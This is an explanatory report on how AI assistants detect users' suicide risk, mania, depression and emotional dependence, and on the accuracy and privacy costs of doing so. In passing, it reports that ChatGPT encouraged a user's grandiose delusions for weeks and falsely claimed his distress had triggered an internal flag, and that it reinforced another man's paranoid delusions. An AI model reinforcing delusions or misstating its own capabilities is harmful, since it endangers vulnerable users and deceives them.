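# The privacy and autonomy costs of AI assistants inferring users' mental states

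## What it means for an assistant to infer a mental state

AI assistants are general-purpose chatbots, such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, that people use for writing, programming, search and advice. Many people also talk to them about how they feel. In a survey of US adults cited in *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026), 24% reported using chatbots for mental health. Anthropic, which makes Claude, has estimated that 2.9% of conversations with Claude are "affective", a category that covers emotional support, advice and companionship.

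Some companies now estimate users' mental states from their conversations with AI assistants. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, looks for signs of suicidal intent, psychosis, mania and emotional dependence on the chatbot. Anthropic runs software on Claude.ai that scans for talk of suicide and self-harm. An estimate can change the assistant's reply, put a helpline number on the screen or bring the conversation to another person's attention.

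### Disclosure and inference

Mental-state inference is an estimate of a user's mood, disorder or risk that goes beyond what the user has plainly said. A disclosure is something the user deliberately tells the assistant about their own state, such as "I have bipolar disorder" or "I have been thinking about suicide".

OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) describes someone who enthusiastically tells ChatGPT that they can drive around the clock, because after two nights without sleep they have realized they are invincible. The person has disclosed the lost sleep and the confidence, but the assistant would have to infer that they may be manic. They would probably reject that inference at that moment.

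Users can limit what they disclose by not typing it, but inference is harder to limit because it can draw on messages they thought were about something else. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes training ChatGPT to connect subtle cues across a conversation, and sometimes across separate conversations, so that a request that looks ordinary by itself can count as a warning sign when read with earlier ones. Disclosure and inference are sometimes hard to separate. A user who writes "I can't do this anymore" may be frustrated with a spreadsheet or may not want to live, and any reader, human or machine, has to guess which.

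An assistant may infer four kinds of mental state. The simplest is a passing emotion, such as frustration or fear. An assistant needs some sense of the user's emotions to choose a tone, and the user can correct a wrong guess in the next message.

A symptom level measures how badly symptoms have troubled a person over a period, usually weeks. Clinicians mostly assess it by asking the person. The Patient Health Questionnaire (PHQ), for example, is a short self-report scale of depressive symptoms on which a score of 10 or more usually counts as a positive screen. Software that infers a symptom level estimates such a score from text the user wrote for other reasons.

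A disorder is a diagnosis, such as major depression or schizophrenia. To make one, a clinician considers not only how severe the symptoms are but also how long they have lasted, how far they disrupt the person's life, and whether a drug or a physical illness explains them better.

An assessment of imminent risk is a forecast of what a person may do soon. People with no diagnosis can be in danger, and most people with a diagnosis are not in danger on a given day. Anthropic can therefore state in its suicide and self-harm protocol that Claude is not intended to provide diagnoses and, without contradiction, commit in the same document to detecting expressions of suicide risk. This distinction may not reassure a user who regards a suicide-risk flag as medical information, whatever the company calls it.

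Emotional dependence on a chatbot fits none of these neatly. OpenAI defines the worrying form as potential signs of exclusive attachment to the model at the expense of relationships, well-being or obligations. This pattern of use most resembles a symptom level, but OpenAI's definition isn't based on an established scale like the PHQ.

### Flags, thresholds and errors

The detection software is often a classifier, which Anthropic describes as a small AI model that scans the content of active conversations. Such a classifier typically scores each message or conversation. If the score is above a set level, called the threshold, the system adds a flag, or mark, to the message, the conversation or the account.

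For *I Just Don't Want to Be a Burden*, Varadarajan, Fishbein and colleagues (2026) searched 3,342,335 Reddit posts from 33 communities for posts that mentioned both AI use and severe distress. Their software compared every sentence in a post with example sentences expressing suicide-related risk, and scored the post by its closest match. It scored AI use the same way. With thresholds of 0.50 for risk and 0.30 for AI use, 2,008 posts remained. To set these thresholds, the researchers read the 20 lowest-scoring posts that each candidate value let through, and chose values at which at least half of those posts really mentioned the subject. Accepting errors in up to half of the borderline cases is reasonable when a mistake takes a researcher a minute of reading, but it would be harder to justify if each flag led to a phone call to someone's family.

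The terms for such errors come from medical testing and can be defined with a small example. Suppose 100 people use an assistant, 10 of them are in crisis, and the system flags 17.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| In crisis | 8 | 2 | 10 |
| Not in crisis | 9 | 81 | 90 |
| Total | 17 | 83 | 100 |

The base rate is the share of people who have the condition, here 10%. Sensitivity is the share of true cases that the system flags, here 8 of 10, or 80%. Specificity is the share of non-cases that it does not flag, here 81 of 90, or 90%. Positive predictive value is the share of flagged people who are true cases, here 8 of 17, or about 47%. Someone who receives an alert needs to know the positive predictive value, which is often much lower than they would expect from the sensitivity and specificity.

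Lowering the threshold changes all of these except the base rate. The system might then catch 9 of the 10 people in crisis but wrongly flag 18 others, which would reduce the positive predictive value to a third. OpenAI acknowledges this trade-off in a footnote to its prevalence figures, writing that useful detection means tolerating some false positives. The conditions at issue are also far rarer in real use than the table's 10% base rate.

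Users generally cannot inspect how an assistant infers their mental state. In *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis*, Adler (2025) reviewed more than a million words of conversation between ChatGPT and Allan Brooks, whom the chatbot had encouraged for nearly a month to believe that the fate of the world was in his hands. When Brooks tried to report what had happened, ChatGPT replied that his distressed language had automatically triggered a critical internal flag. Brooks had no way to check this claim, which Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, counts among the false promises ChatGPT made to him about what it could do.

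### How many people are involved

The most widely used figures are in OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), published on October 27 of that year. OpenAI estimated that in a given week:

- 0.07% of users, and 0.01% of messages, show possible signs of mental health emergencies related to psychosis or mania
- 0.15% of users have conversations that point explicitly to possible suicidal plans or intent, and 0.05% of messages state or hint at suicidal thoughts or intent
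- 0.15% of users, and 0.03% of messages, show potentially heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT.

ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users at the time. Platformer's *OpenAI maps out the chatbot mental health crisis* estimates that about 560,000 people showed signs of psychosis or mania, 1.2 million showed signs of suicidal plans, and 1.2 million had a possibly unhealthy attachment. Some people fall into more than one group, so adding the three figures would overstate the total.

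These numbers come from OpenAI's own detection system. The company wrote the definitions and applied them to a statistical sample of conversations, according to *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, by the New York Times reporters Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025). OpenAI warned that small differences in method can shift the results a lot when measuring something so rare. For example, if the system wrongly marked one in a thousand users who had no suicidal plans, and nobody corrected for it, those mistakes alone would produce a figure of 0.1%, two thirds of the published estimate.

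The figures may also be too low. The weekly user estimate for suicide counts only explicit indicators, so it excludes people who only hint at a plan. Mental health professionals told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that OpenAI may be understating the risk, because studies suggest that 5% to 15% of the population could be prone to delusional thinking. The two numbers can both be right, since a person prone to delusions may not show signs of them to a chatbot in a given week. The estimates also don't show whether ChatGPT causes any of the distress. Platformer points out that 12.6% of Americans aged 18 to 25 had serious thoughts of suicide in 2024, so a service with hundreds of millions of users was bound to have many users in that state.

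Platformer hoped that OpenAI would publish updated data within six months or a year, but OpenAI does not seem to have done so. NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (August 2026) still multiplied the 0.15% figure by 900 million weekly users to get 1.35 million people. This larger count reflects ChatGPT's growth, not a new measurement. Varadarajan and colleagues cited the same percentage in November 2026.

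Anthropic has since released *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), which analyzed 1.5 million Claude conversations for the risk that the assistant would distort a user's beliefs, values or actions. According to Anthropic's summary, the potential for distortion was severe in roughly 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 conversations, depending on the subject. The Decoder reports how often the study found factors that raised the risk: user vulnerability in 1 in 300 interactions, emotional attachment to the AI in 1 in 1,200, and reliance or dependency in 1 in 2,500. These are shares of interactions, while OpenAI's headline figures are shares of weekly users, so comparing them cannot show which company's users are worse off. Both sets of figures suggest that each company can find such states, by its own definitions, at rates well below 1%.

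### From social media to assistants

Automated detection of suicide risk was already familiar from social media. The British charity Samaritans briefly offered a tool for scanning tweets in 2014, and Facebook began running its own system in 2017. Those systems mostly analyzed posts written for an audience, whereas a conversation with an assistant usually has none, which is part of its appeal.

In 2020, OpenAI's technology powered Replika, an app for creating chatbot companions, and distraught users wrote on forums that they needed their companions to manage depression and suicidal tendencies. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, some OpenAI staff thought the arrangement too risky, while others argued that adults should be free to do as they wanted. The two companies eventually stopped working together. As late as the spring of 2025, OpenAI's investigators were searching conversations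 for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation material, but not for self-harm or psychological distress.

That changed after several deaths. In August 2025 the parents of a 16-year-old who had killed himself that spring sued OpenAI. The same week, as Axios reported in *OpenAI to safeguard ChatGPT for teens and people in crisis* (2025), news emerged that a 56-year-old man had killed his mother and himself after ChatGPT reinforced his paranoid delusions. By November the New York Times had found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine of them were hospitalized and three died. OpenAI also faced five wrongful-death suits by then.

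In late August, OpenAI responded by admitting that its classifiers sometimes underestimated the severity of what they scanned, and said it was adjusting the thresholds. It promised to work on recognizing mania and other distress besides suicidal intent, and said it was considering letting users ask ChatGPT to contact someone on their behalf. It also said it was not referring self-harm cases to the police, out of respect for users' privacy. By November, the company was searching for discussions of suicide and self-harm.

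In February, OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) reported that a court had combined a number of the lawsuits into one California proceeding and that the plaintiffs' lawyers planned to file more. In May, the company launched Trusted Contact, an optional feature through which it may notify a person the user has chosen (*Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT*, 2026). In June, several US states subpoenaed OpenAI over the safety of its users, according to the Associated Press's *OpenAI hit with multistate probe into possible user harm* (2026).

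### Three users and the question they raise

Three invented adults show why detection is hard to judge in general terms.

A novelist drafting a chapter in which a character dies by suicide asks an assistant for help with the character's thoughts on the last evening. The text is explicit throughout, but the novelist is in no danger.

A woman whose husband died in the spring writes that on some mornings she would rather not wake up. She has no plan, and by the time she has made coffee the thought has usually gone.

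A man who has a plan never mentions it. Over two weeks, in separate conversations, he asks how to find a new home for his dog and how to word a letter to a brother he has not spoken to in years.

Software that looks for explicit language would rank the novelist first and the man last. Anthropic's classifier is designed to cover fictional scenarios centered on suicide, so the novelist would probably see a banner with helpline numbers, a minor interruption. The bereaved woman might welcome the same banner but be appalled if the flag reached her employer or the police. To find the man, the software would have to connect ordinary questions across conversations, which would also mean examining those of many people who are only rehoming a dog.

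The death of Sophie Rottenberg, a 29-year-old health policy analyst, reported by NPR, shows why an assistant might try to infer a user's mental state. No person knew the depth of her distress, which she kept from her parents, her closest friend and her therapist. She wrote about it to ChatGPT over months, in a record of nearly 1,800 pages, and ChatGPT recommended a crisis line.

The people whom detection is meant to help may not want it. Varadarajan and colleagues surveyed 202 adults who had recently had mental health problems and had used AI for emotional support. Most already had clinical care, and the most common reason given for using AI was not wanting to burden others. The more severe their clinical problems, the less they favored crisis escalation (broadly, any step that takes a conversation beyond the chat). This could be a considered preference, fear of what escalation brings, or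 part of the illness, and each interpretation would support a different policy. The harm that detection actually prevents has to be weighed against its effect on everyone whose conversations it covers, who lose some privacy and some say over who gets involved in their lives.

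## How a conversation becomes an estimate of someone's state

An estimate of a user's mental state starts with what the user types. Before software can score that text, someone has to decide which features of the conversation matter, and part of the system has to check for them.

### Signals in a conversation

The clearest signal is an explicit statement such as "I want to die". Even this needs some interpretation, because the user may be quoting a song or writing dialogue for a character.

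Indirect wording takes more guesswork. In 2025 OpenAI revised its Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, to make explicit that they should pay closer attention to indirect signs of suicide risk. Some users invent their own wording. In *Beyond Simulations*, Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues (2026) examined 20,000 conversations with Ash, a purpose-built mental-health chatbot made by Slingshot AI, which employs several of the researchers. One user had taught Ash a private code in which shapes and symbols stood for self-harm and suicidal thoughts, and colors showed how strong the thoughts were. Black meant the user was thinking about it intensely, and red meant the user was about to act.

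*A Survey of Large Language Models for Perception and Measurement* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes active assessment, in which a language model questions a person as an interviewer would, from passive assessment, in which it infers their state from text such as diaries or social media posts. Passive assessment can use subtle linguistic markers, countable features of text such as how often the writer uses the word "I". OpenAI, Anthropic and Google don't list word counts among their signals, but a classifier trained on examples may learn such patterns without anyone specifying them.

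OpenAI has ChatGPT suggest a break during very long sessions, which requires only a timer. Session length alone can't establish emotional dependence, since someone who spends six hours with an assistant may be writing software. OpenAI's definition of emotional dependence is based on harm to relationships, well-being or obligations, so to apply it the system needs evidence about the user's life outside the chat.

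Finally, earlier messages in a conversation can change the meaning of later ones. Before an update in May 2026, OpenAI tested ChatGPT on long simulated conversations where this happens, and found that the rate of safe responses rose by 50% in suicide and self-harm cases. OpenAI gave no starting rate, so the rise could be, for example, from 40% to 60% or from 60% to 90%.

### Who decides what counts as a sign

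Before software can look for signs of mania, someone has to write down what those signs are. OpenAI does this in guides it calls taxonomies, which describe the properties of sensitive conversations and the replies OpenAI does and doesn't want from its models. The taxonomies cover the same three areas as OpenAI's prevalence figures. The mental health taxonomy covers psychosis and mania, as well as milder signs such as isolated delusions.

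OpenAI did not give depression its own area, reasoning that its work on suicide already addressed the most acute form. A user who is severely depressed but not suicidal may therefore fall outside all three areas.

OpenAI asks outside mental health experts to review its definitions. More than 170 clinicians supported its research in 2025 by writing ideal answers, analyzing and rating ChatGPT's replies, or giving general advice. Most of this work concerned what the assistant should say. Clinicians agreed with each other 71% to 77% of the time on whether a reply was desirable, but this figure does not measure how often they would agree that a particular user was manic.

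The same caution applies to the test scores in OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025). OpenAI used language models to grade ChatGPT's replies in conversations where the user showed signs of delusions, psychosis or mania. The share of acceptable replies rose from 27% to 93% between August and October 2025. Because OpenAI chose test conversations in which the signs were present, this improvement doesn't show how well ChatGPT would find such users among hundreds of millions of others.

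Anthropic relies on in-house experts to decide how Claude should behave in sensitive conversations. It also works with ThroughLine, which maintains a directory of crisis helplines, and with the International Association for Suicide Prevention, which gathers advice from clinicians, researchers and people who have had suicidal thoughts.

### Inside the model as it replies

The chat model itself infers a person's state whenever it chooses how to respond to someone who seems upset, usually without a separate score. Anthropic influences this inference through a system prompt (instructions that Claude receives before each conversation on Claude.ai) and through reinforcement learning (training that rewards the model for appropriate answers).

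Researchers have tested language models on theory of mind, the ability to work out what other people think and feel. Li and colleagues cite a study in which GPT-4, a model from 2023, did about as well as adults on stories involving sarcasm and white lies. They also cite evidence that many models failed when researchers made trivial changes to such tasks. They conclude that language models can help with structured jobs such as symptom screening but can't yet replace validated tests or clinical judgment when the stakes are high. Many of the results they review come from models that are now several generations old.

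A chat model has one advantage over other detection software because it can ask users what they mean. If a user working on a spreadsheet writes "I can't do this anymore", the model can ask whether they are talking about the spreadsheet.

Jones Bell and Richardson (2026) write in *An update on our mental health work* that Google has been training its assistant, Gemini, to help recognize when someone may be in an acute mental health situation. If a conversation suggests that the user may need mental health information, Gemini shows a "Help is available" panel. If the conversation suggests a potential crisis involving suicide or self-harm, Gemini shows a one-touch link to a crisis line and keeps the option to seek professional help visible for the rest of the conversation.

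Google executives Jones Bell and Richardson do not explain whether a separate classifier triggers Gemini's crisis prompts or how strong the evidence has to be. In the Markkula Center for Applied Ethics' *Google Updates Suicide, Self-Harm Safeguards in Gemini as AI Lawsuits Mount*, Guadalupe Hayes-Mota, who directs the bioethics program at Santa Clara University, asked who makes the decision when a crisis prompt appears, and how.

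### In a separate classifier

A classifier often begins by turning text into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the text's meaning. Texts with similar meanings get similar lists. Real embeddings contain hundreds or thousands of numbers, but two are enough to show the arithmetic.

Suppose that "I don't want to be here anymore" has the embedding (0.6, 0.8), and that a known example of suicidal language has (0.8, 0.6). A common measure of similarity multiplies the matching numbers and adds the results: 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.96, where 1 is the maximum. A question about train times, at (0.6, −0.8), would score 0 against the same example. This calculation takes so little computing time that it can be run on every message. But it is crude, because someone bored at a party might type the same sentence and get the same score.

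A language model used as a judge is slower but can use more context. It takes the conversation and written instructions about what to look for, and returns a verdict. It may detect that the speaker is a character in a story. Its verdict can also change between runs on the same conversation.

Ash uses both methods, according to Stamatis and colleagues. An embeddings-based model, tuned to miss as little as possible, flags messages that may involve suicide or self-harm, and a language model then checks them. If the language model confirms the risk, the app displays a banner with crisis resources and monitors Ash's replies more closely for up to five turns.

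This classifier can't see what Ash is writing, so their assessments can differ. When the user with the private code later wrote only in symbols and colors, the classifier flagged nothing, but Ash recognized the code and offered crisis resources. If someone mentions suicidal thoughts from years ago, the banner may appear while Ash continues an ordinary supportive conversation.

To audit the system, the researchers had another language model judge each conversation four times. For September 2025, conversations that the classifier had missed were sent to clinicians if they received at least one positive verdict. This produced more false alarms than the clinicians could keep up with, so the researchers required three positive verdicts for the December conversations. Of the 10,000 September conversations, the judge flagged 576 under the looser rule, and only 258 of those would have met the stricter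 one. The judge and its instructions stayed the same, so what counted as a possible case depended partly on how much time the clinicians had to read.

Anthropic's descriptions of its classifier are less detailed and include neither the threshold nor how much of a conversation it scores at once. *Crisis Helpline Support in Claude* explains that the crisis helpline banner on Claude.ai comes from a separate detection system, not from Claude itself. The company would rather offer support that someone doesn't need than miss a person who could use it, which suggests the threshold is low. If a user dismisses the banner, it stays hidden for about two hours.

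Anthropic's protocol covers fiction as well as people seeking advice about someone else in distress. A banner may therefore mean only that the software detected the subject of suicide, not that it classified the user as suicidal. The user can't easily tell which, and neither could anyone who later saw a record of the flag without the conversation.

### In a router

A router chooses which model answers. OpenAI's *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025) announced that ChatGPT's router would soon send some sensitive conversations, such as those with signs of acute distress, to a reasoning model, regardless of which model the user had selected. Reasoning models spend longer working through a problem before they answer, and in OpenAI's tests they followed safety guidelines more consistently.

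Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, said in a statement reproduced on the programmer Simon Willison's weblog that the router worked message by message, that each switch was temporary, and that ChatGPT would tell users which model was active if they asked. He described the trigger as "sensitive and emotional topics". The Decoder pointed out that this was broader than the acute distress in the first announcement.

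The router must estimate the user's condition to detect acute distress, but it can detect an emotional topic just by recognizing what the conversation is about. The broader trigger requires a weaker inference about each person but affects far more people, including those discussing a friend's divorce or a sad film. Users can see a banner, whereas the only sign of a switch between models may be that the next reply sounds different. Some users objected to this and to having their choice of model overridden.

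### In ordinary memory

ChatGPT can also carry information between conversations. Its memory feature, launched in April 2024, keeps notes so that users don't have to repeat themselves, but these notes can include a good deal about users' mental states.

*The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Wu and colleagues, 2026) analyzed the ChatGPT histories of 80 people who had requested their data under European privacy law and donated it for research. The histories contained 2,050 memory entries, and ChatGPT wrote 96% of them without an explicit request from the user to remember, save or forget something.

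About 52% of the entries contained psychological content, though much of it had nothing to do with mental health. The researchers counted goals and preferences as "desires", which appeared in 73% of the psychological entries. Emotions appeared in 14%, or about 7% of all entries. One of these entries recorded that the user sometimes felt lonely despite having friends and family.

Most entries were faithful to what users had written. A language model that compared the entries with users' earlier messages and memories rated 77% as directly stated or paraphrased and another 14% as logical inferences. It found weak support or none for the remaining 9%, although some of that information may have come from uploaded files that the model didn't have access to. When one user asked for bands like Nirvana, ChatGPT recorded that the user liked Nirvana. A mistake about music hardly matters, but ChatGPT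 could similarly record that a user has bipolar disorder because they asked about it.

Larger collections show the same pattern. Garimella's *What does ChatGPT remember about you?* found signs of an explicit request for only 0.6% of 12,112 entries from 766 users. Zaman and Hoque's *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (2026), which studied 1,057 users in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan, found that the system had written over 95% of entries without being asked. The two analyses may share some data, so their findings may not be independent.

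Zaman and Hoque also report that memory tends to condense temporary symptoms into permanent diagnostic traits. For example, a few bad weeks after a move might be recorded as "has depression". This would be a serious distortion because the length of an episode is part of the diagnosis.

Such notes can support further inferences. Garimella gave each user's entries to GPT-5, which judged that 46 of 577 users, or 8%, depended on ChatGPT for mental health support. Garimella describes this work as a first pass, and the judgments may be wrong. Still, producing them from notes that ChatGPT had written for convenience took only a few hours and less than $10.

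OpenAI's guidance on whether ChatGPT remembers health information is inconsistent. A help page about ChatGPT's annual review feature says that OpenAI trains the assistant not to remember health details proactively unless users ask. *Memory in ChatGPT*, also from OpenAI, warns that sensitive information can appear in Memory if users share it. Dash and colleagues found that 35% of their participants had health-related information in memory, which fits the warning better.

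These studies examined an older system of separate notes. In June 2026 OpenAI began rolling out a version in which a background process combines many chats into a summary and keeps it up to date. OpenAI's *Dreaming* gives the example of a trip to Singapore, which the system puts in the past tense once the date has passed. A depressive episode has no set end date, so if the user recovers and never mentions it, the software may not be prompted to revise the summary.

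### In safety summaries

In October 2025 Johannes Heidecke, who leads OpenAI's safety systems, told Platformer that context from past conversations could help ChatGPT respond better to people in distress. Seven months later OpenAI introduced safety summaries, short notes about earlier signs of risk. A model trained for safety reasoning writes them. OpenAI says it keeps them only for a limited time and uses them only when relevant to a serious safety concern. For now they cover suicide, self-harm and harm to others. Mental health experts advised on when to create a summary, how much earlier context to include and how long ChatGPT should consider it.

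Safety summaries differ from ordinary memory in purpose and in how much control the user has.

| | Safety summary | Ordinary memory |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Recognizing serious risk | Personalizing replies |
| Content | Earlier signs of possible harm | Preferences, plans and personal details |
| Duration | A limited time | Until the system updates it or the user deletes it |
| If the user turns Memory off | Safety uses of context continue | Personalization from memory stops |

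Safety-relevant context can also carry over into a temporary chat, which creates no ordinary memories. Someone who opens one to talk about a bad night without leaving a record may not expect this.

Across more than 4,000 evaluations, the summaries scored an average of 4.93 out of 5 for safety relevance and 4.34 for factuality. OpenAI concluded that they were generally accurate, but did not explain who or what assigned the scores, or how many summaries contained an error. The factuality average could result from about two thirds of the summaries scoring 4 and the rest 5, which might reflect minor errors, or from about one in six scoring 1 and the rest 5.

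The effect of an error in a safety summary would depend on whether it recorded a false risk or missed a real one. Suppose a woman describes the plot of a film, and the summary records that she plans to end her life. When she asks for help with her will a week later, ChatGPT might respond with concern and a helpline number, and she would not know why. She could correct an ordinary memory, but OpenAI's announcement describes no way for users to read or correct a safety summary. If the summary instead left out a real plan to end her life, ChatGPT might treat her request as routine.

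OpenAI also tested ordinary conversations and found that users had no meaningful preference between replies written with and without safety summaries. This is reassuring about the typical user, but the test could miss harm to the few who have a false summary, because even a severe effect on them would barely change the average.

The potential benefit is large. OpenAI simulated cases in which risk emerged across several conversations. Safe responses by GPT-5.5 Instant, the default model at the time, improved by 39% for suicide and self-harm and by 52% for harm to others.

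### Where the three users could be misread

An embeddings-based classifier would probably flag the novelist's chapter, though a language model acting as a judge could identify it as fiction. In ChatGPT, a router that responds to emotional topics might switch models halfway through the scene, which might change the prose. The worst mistake could come later, if a summary recorded the despair without saying that it belonged to a fictional character.

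The bereaved woman's remark that she would rather not wake up is harder to classify. A judge might flag it on two readings out of four, and whether she counted as a case would then depend entirely on the threshold. The chat model could do better by asking whether she has thought about acting on the feeling. Memory poses a different risk, because a note written in the spring might still describe her as depressed in the autumn and affect the advice she gets about returning to work.

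The man with a plan asks separate questions about his dog and the letter to his brother, and a classifier would find almost no sign of risk in either. Safety summaries are meant to connect conversations, but in OpenAI's description of how they help, the first conversation already contains subtle signs of risk. The man's first conversation is about finding a good home for his dog, so the system may have no reason to write a summary.

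ChatGPT's ordinary memory might well contain both facts, since it routinely saves plans and family details. A feature built for travel tips and shopping advice would then hold the information needed for the right inference, though the same two facts would also fit a man about to move abroad.

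## How accurate the estimates are

An accuracy figure depends on what the software estimates and on what researchers count as the right answer. For depression, they usually compare the estimate with a questionnaire the user filled in. For suicidal talk, they compare it with the judgment of clinicians who read the same conversation, and for suicidal behavior, they check what the person later did. Software can do well on one test and badly on another.

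### Depression in ordinary ChatGPT use

For *Depression Symptoms and Relational Patterns in 187k ChatGPT Histories* (2026), Sehgal, Folk and colleagues recruited 766 ChatGPT users in the US, the UK and Canada through Prolific, a website for paid research participants. The users donated their chat histories, which contained 187,093 conversations, and completed the PHQ-8, a depression questionnaire that covers the previous two weeks and omits the PHQ-9's question about suicidal thoughts. Of the 766 users, 195 (25%) scored 10 or more.

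The two groups used ChatGPT somewhat differently. People with higher scores had a larger share of their conversations about mental health (5.7% against 3.1%) and between 11 p.m. and 5 a.m. (14.2% against 9.7%). They also typed about 31 first-person singular pronouns per thousand words, against 25. These are averages, and the groups overlapped heavily, with many people who had few symptoms also using ChatGPT late at night.

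The researchers tested whether language alone could identify the individuals who had scored 10 or more. They counted how often each person used words from categories such as pronouns, negations and anxiety, trained a simple statistical model on these counts, and evaluated it on people whose data they had left out of the training. The best version reached an AUROC of 0.591, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that the model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen person from the group with more symptoms than to one from the other group.

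At its default threshold, the model flagged roughly 279 people, of whom about 95 (34%) had scored 10 or more and 184 had not. It missed about 100 others who had scored 10 or more, so it found 49% of that group. The model was only a little more accurate than flagging people at random, which would have been right 25% of the time.

Sehgal and colleagues conclude that this level of accuracy is insufficient for screening or triage, and too low to justify "silent screening from private histories". They also stress that their data can't show whether ChatGPT made anyone better or worse. They suggest more modest uses, such as offering people an optional summary of recurring themes in their conversations.

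A language model might do better than software that counts words, because it can often distinguish a user who feels worthless from one whose fictional character does. The timing was also unfavorable, because the histories covered a median of 13 active months and the questionnaire covered only two weeks. In the two weeks before the survey, about one participant in six had no conversations, and the rest had a median of seven. Better software would still have to work with what people type, and even among the higher scorers, only about 6% of conversations were mainly about mental health.

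### Depression in chats with a mental-health chatbot

People who open a mental-health app tend to describe their mood, sleep and daily life without being asked. In *Fine-tuning LLMs for Passive Depression Severity Estimation from AI Mental Health Dialogue*, Tieleman, Bell and colleagues (2026) estimated PHQ-9 scores from such conversations. The PHQ-9 is scored from 0 to 27 and includes the question about suicidal thoughts. Their users had completed it before their first conversation with Ash, the purpose-built chatbot described earlier, and had exchanged at least 10 messages with Ash during the following week.

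The researchers adapted Qwen 3.5, an openly available language model, to predict a user's score on a depression questionnaire from a week of conversation. Few of the 3,111 users they had for training had low scores, so they added 2,413 users who had not completed the questionnaire, using scores guessed by Claude or by earlier versions of their own model. They then tested the finished system, which averages the predictions of two models, on 422 other users whose questionnaire scores they knew.

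| | Sehgal and colleagues | Tieleman and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations | ChatGPT, on any subject | Ash, a mental-health chatbot |
| Method | Counts of word categories | Adapted language models |
| People tested | 766 | 422 |
| Share scoring 10 or more | 25% | 80% |
| AUROC | 0.59 | 0.88 |
| Sensitivity | 49% | 92% |
| Specificity | about 68% | 64% |
| Positive predictive value | 34% | 91% |

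The positive predictive value of 91% is less impressive than it looks because 80% of the people in the test had scored 10 or more, so a program that flagged everyone would have been right 80% of the time. The specificity is more informative. The system wrongly flagged about 30 of the 83 people who scored below 10. In a population where most people are not depressed, the same error rate would produce far more false alarms.

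The system was also weakest at the extremes, because its estimates skewed toward the average of the distressed group it was trained on. Of 29 users with minimal symptoms, it put one in the correct severity band and 10 in the moderate band or higher. Of 127 users with severe symptoms, it placed 51 correctly and rated 20 as moderate or mild. Its average error was about 4 points. Clinicians generally regard a change of 5 points as meaningful, so what looks like a change in the user could easily be the system's error. Tieleman and colleagues say the system needs testing on changes within the same person before anyone uses it to flag deterioration.

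Even so, Ash's estimates were clearly more accurate than those in earlier research. They correlated with the questionnaire scores at 0.67, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. In the older studies that Tieleman and colleagues review, estimates from Facebook posts and text messages correlated with PHQ scores at 0.29 to 0.39. Squaring these correlations shows that Ash's estimates accounted for about 45% of the variation in scores, compared with 8% to 15% for the older systems. An Instagram study reached an AUROC of 0.63 from users' own posts, close to the result for ChatGPT histories.

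Software has also scored well on clinical interviews. Arcan and Niland (2025), in *Evaluating Large Language Models for Anxiety, Depression, and Stress Detection*, trained several models on snippets of up to 50 words from interviews with 142 people. On questions about depression, the best model reached an F1 score of 0.89 out of 1. (F1 combines sensitivity and positive predictive value.) But every snippet was labeled with the speaker's overall score, regardless of its content. One snippet labeled as fairly anxious mentions a memorable trip to Canada and the speaker's love of Los Angeles traffic. It is hard to know what a model learns from such examples, or whether it would work on ordinary requests to an AI assistant, such as fixing a spreadsheet.

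The gap between the ChatGPT and Ash results has at least three possible causes. Ash users talked more about their feelings, the software that read their messages was far more capable, and they wrote those messages within days of completing the questionnaire. The two studies don't show how much each contributed. If the main cause was the software, an assistant company could come close to the Ash result on ordinary conversations by using a better model. If it was what users talked about, the company could do so only for people who already confide in the assistant.

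All seven researchers in the Ash study work for Slingshot AI, which makes the chatbot, and own shares in it. They disclose that the company has a commercial interest in this kind of monitoring.

### Recognizing suicidal talk

The task is easier for software when users talk about suicide directly. Stamatis and colleagues audited 20,000 Ash conversations, half from September 2025 and half from December, for suicidal thoughts and for self-injury without intent to die. Two psychologists read each conversation that a language-model judge had flagged but Ash's own classifier had missed, and a third settled any disagreement.

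| | September | December |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations sampled | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Positive verdicts needed for a flag | 1 of 4 | 3 of 4 |
| Flagged by the judge | 576 | 224 |
| Also caught by Ash's classifier | 300 | 156 |
| Sent to clinicians | 276 | 68 |
| Clinicians found no suicidal thoughts or self-injury | 231 | 33 |
| Clinicians confirmed suicidal thoughts or self-injury | 45 | 35 |
| Confirmed, but Ash gave no crisis resources | 3 | 0 |

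In September, 84% of the conversations that clinicians reviewed were false alarms. In December, under a stricter rule, 49% were. The clinicians reviewed only conversations on which the judge and the classifier disagreed, which were probably harder to assess than the rest. They did not review the 456 conversations that both systems had flagged, so the audit doesn't show how often the classifier, which decides whether users see a banner, raises false alarms.

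The classifier missed at least 80 real cases. Even if all 456 conversations that both the classifier and the judge flagged were real cases, the classifier would have caught only 85% of the real cases the judge flagged. In 77 of the 80 missed cases, Ash itself detected the problem and gave the user crisis resources. The three exceptions all concerned self-injury rather than suicide. In one, the user had typed the ambiguous abbreviation "SH" at the end of the session.

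The judge had first identified all of these cases and might have missed others. To check, the researchers drew a random sample of 600 conversations and had clinicians read them without seeing either system's results. The clinicians found suicidal thoughts or self-injury in six. At the stricter threshold, the judge had flagged all six, along with five of the other 594. Its sensitivity was 100%, its specificity 99.2% and its positive predictive value 54.5% (6 of 11).

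The sensitivity estimate is very uncertain because it is based on only six cases. Its 95% confidence interval is 54% to 100%, so the judge could miss nearly half of real cases. If it had missed one of the six, the estimate would have been 83%. The 95% confidence interval for the positive predictive value, calculated the same way, is about 23% to 83%. The specificity is much more certain because it is based on 594 conversations.

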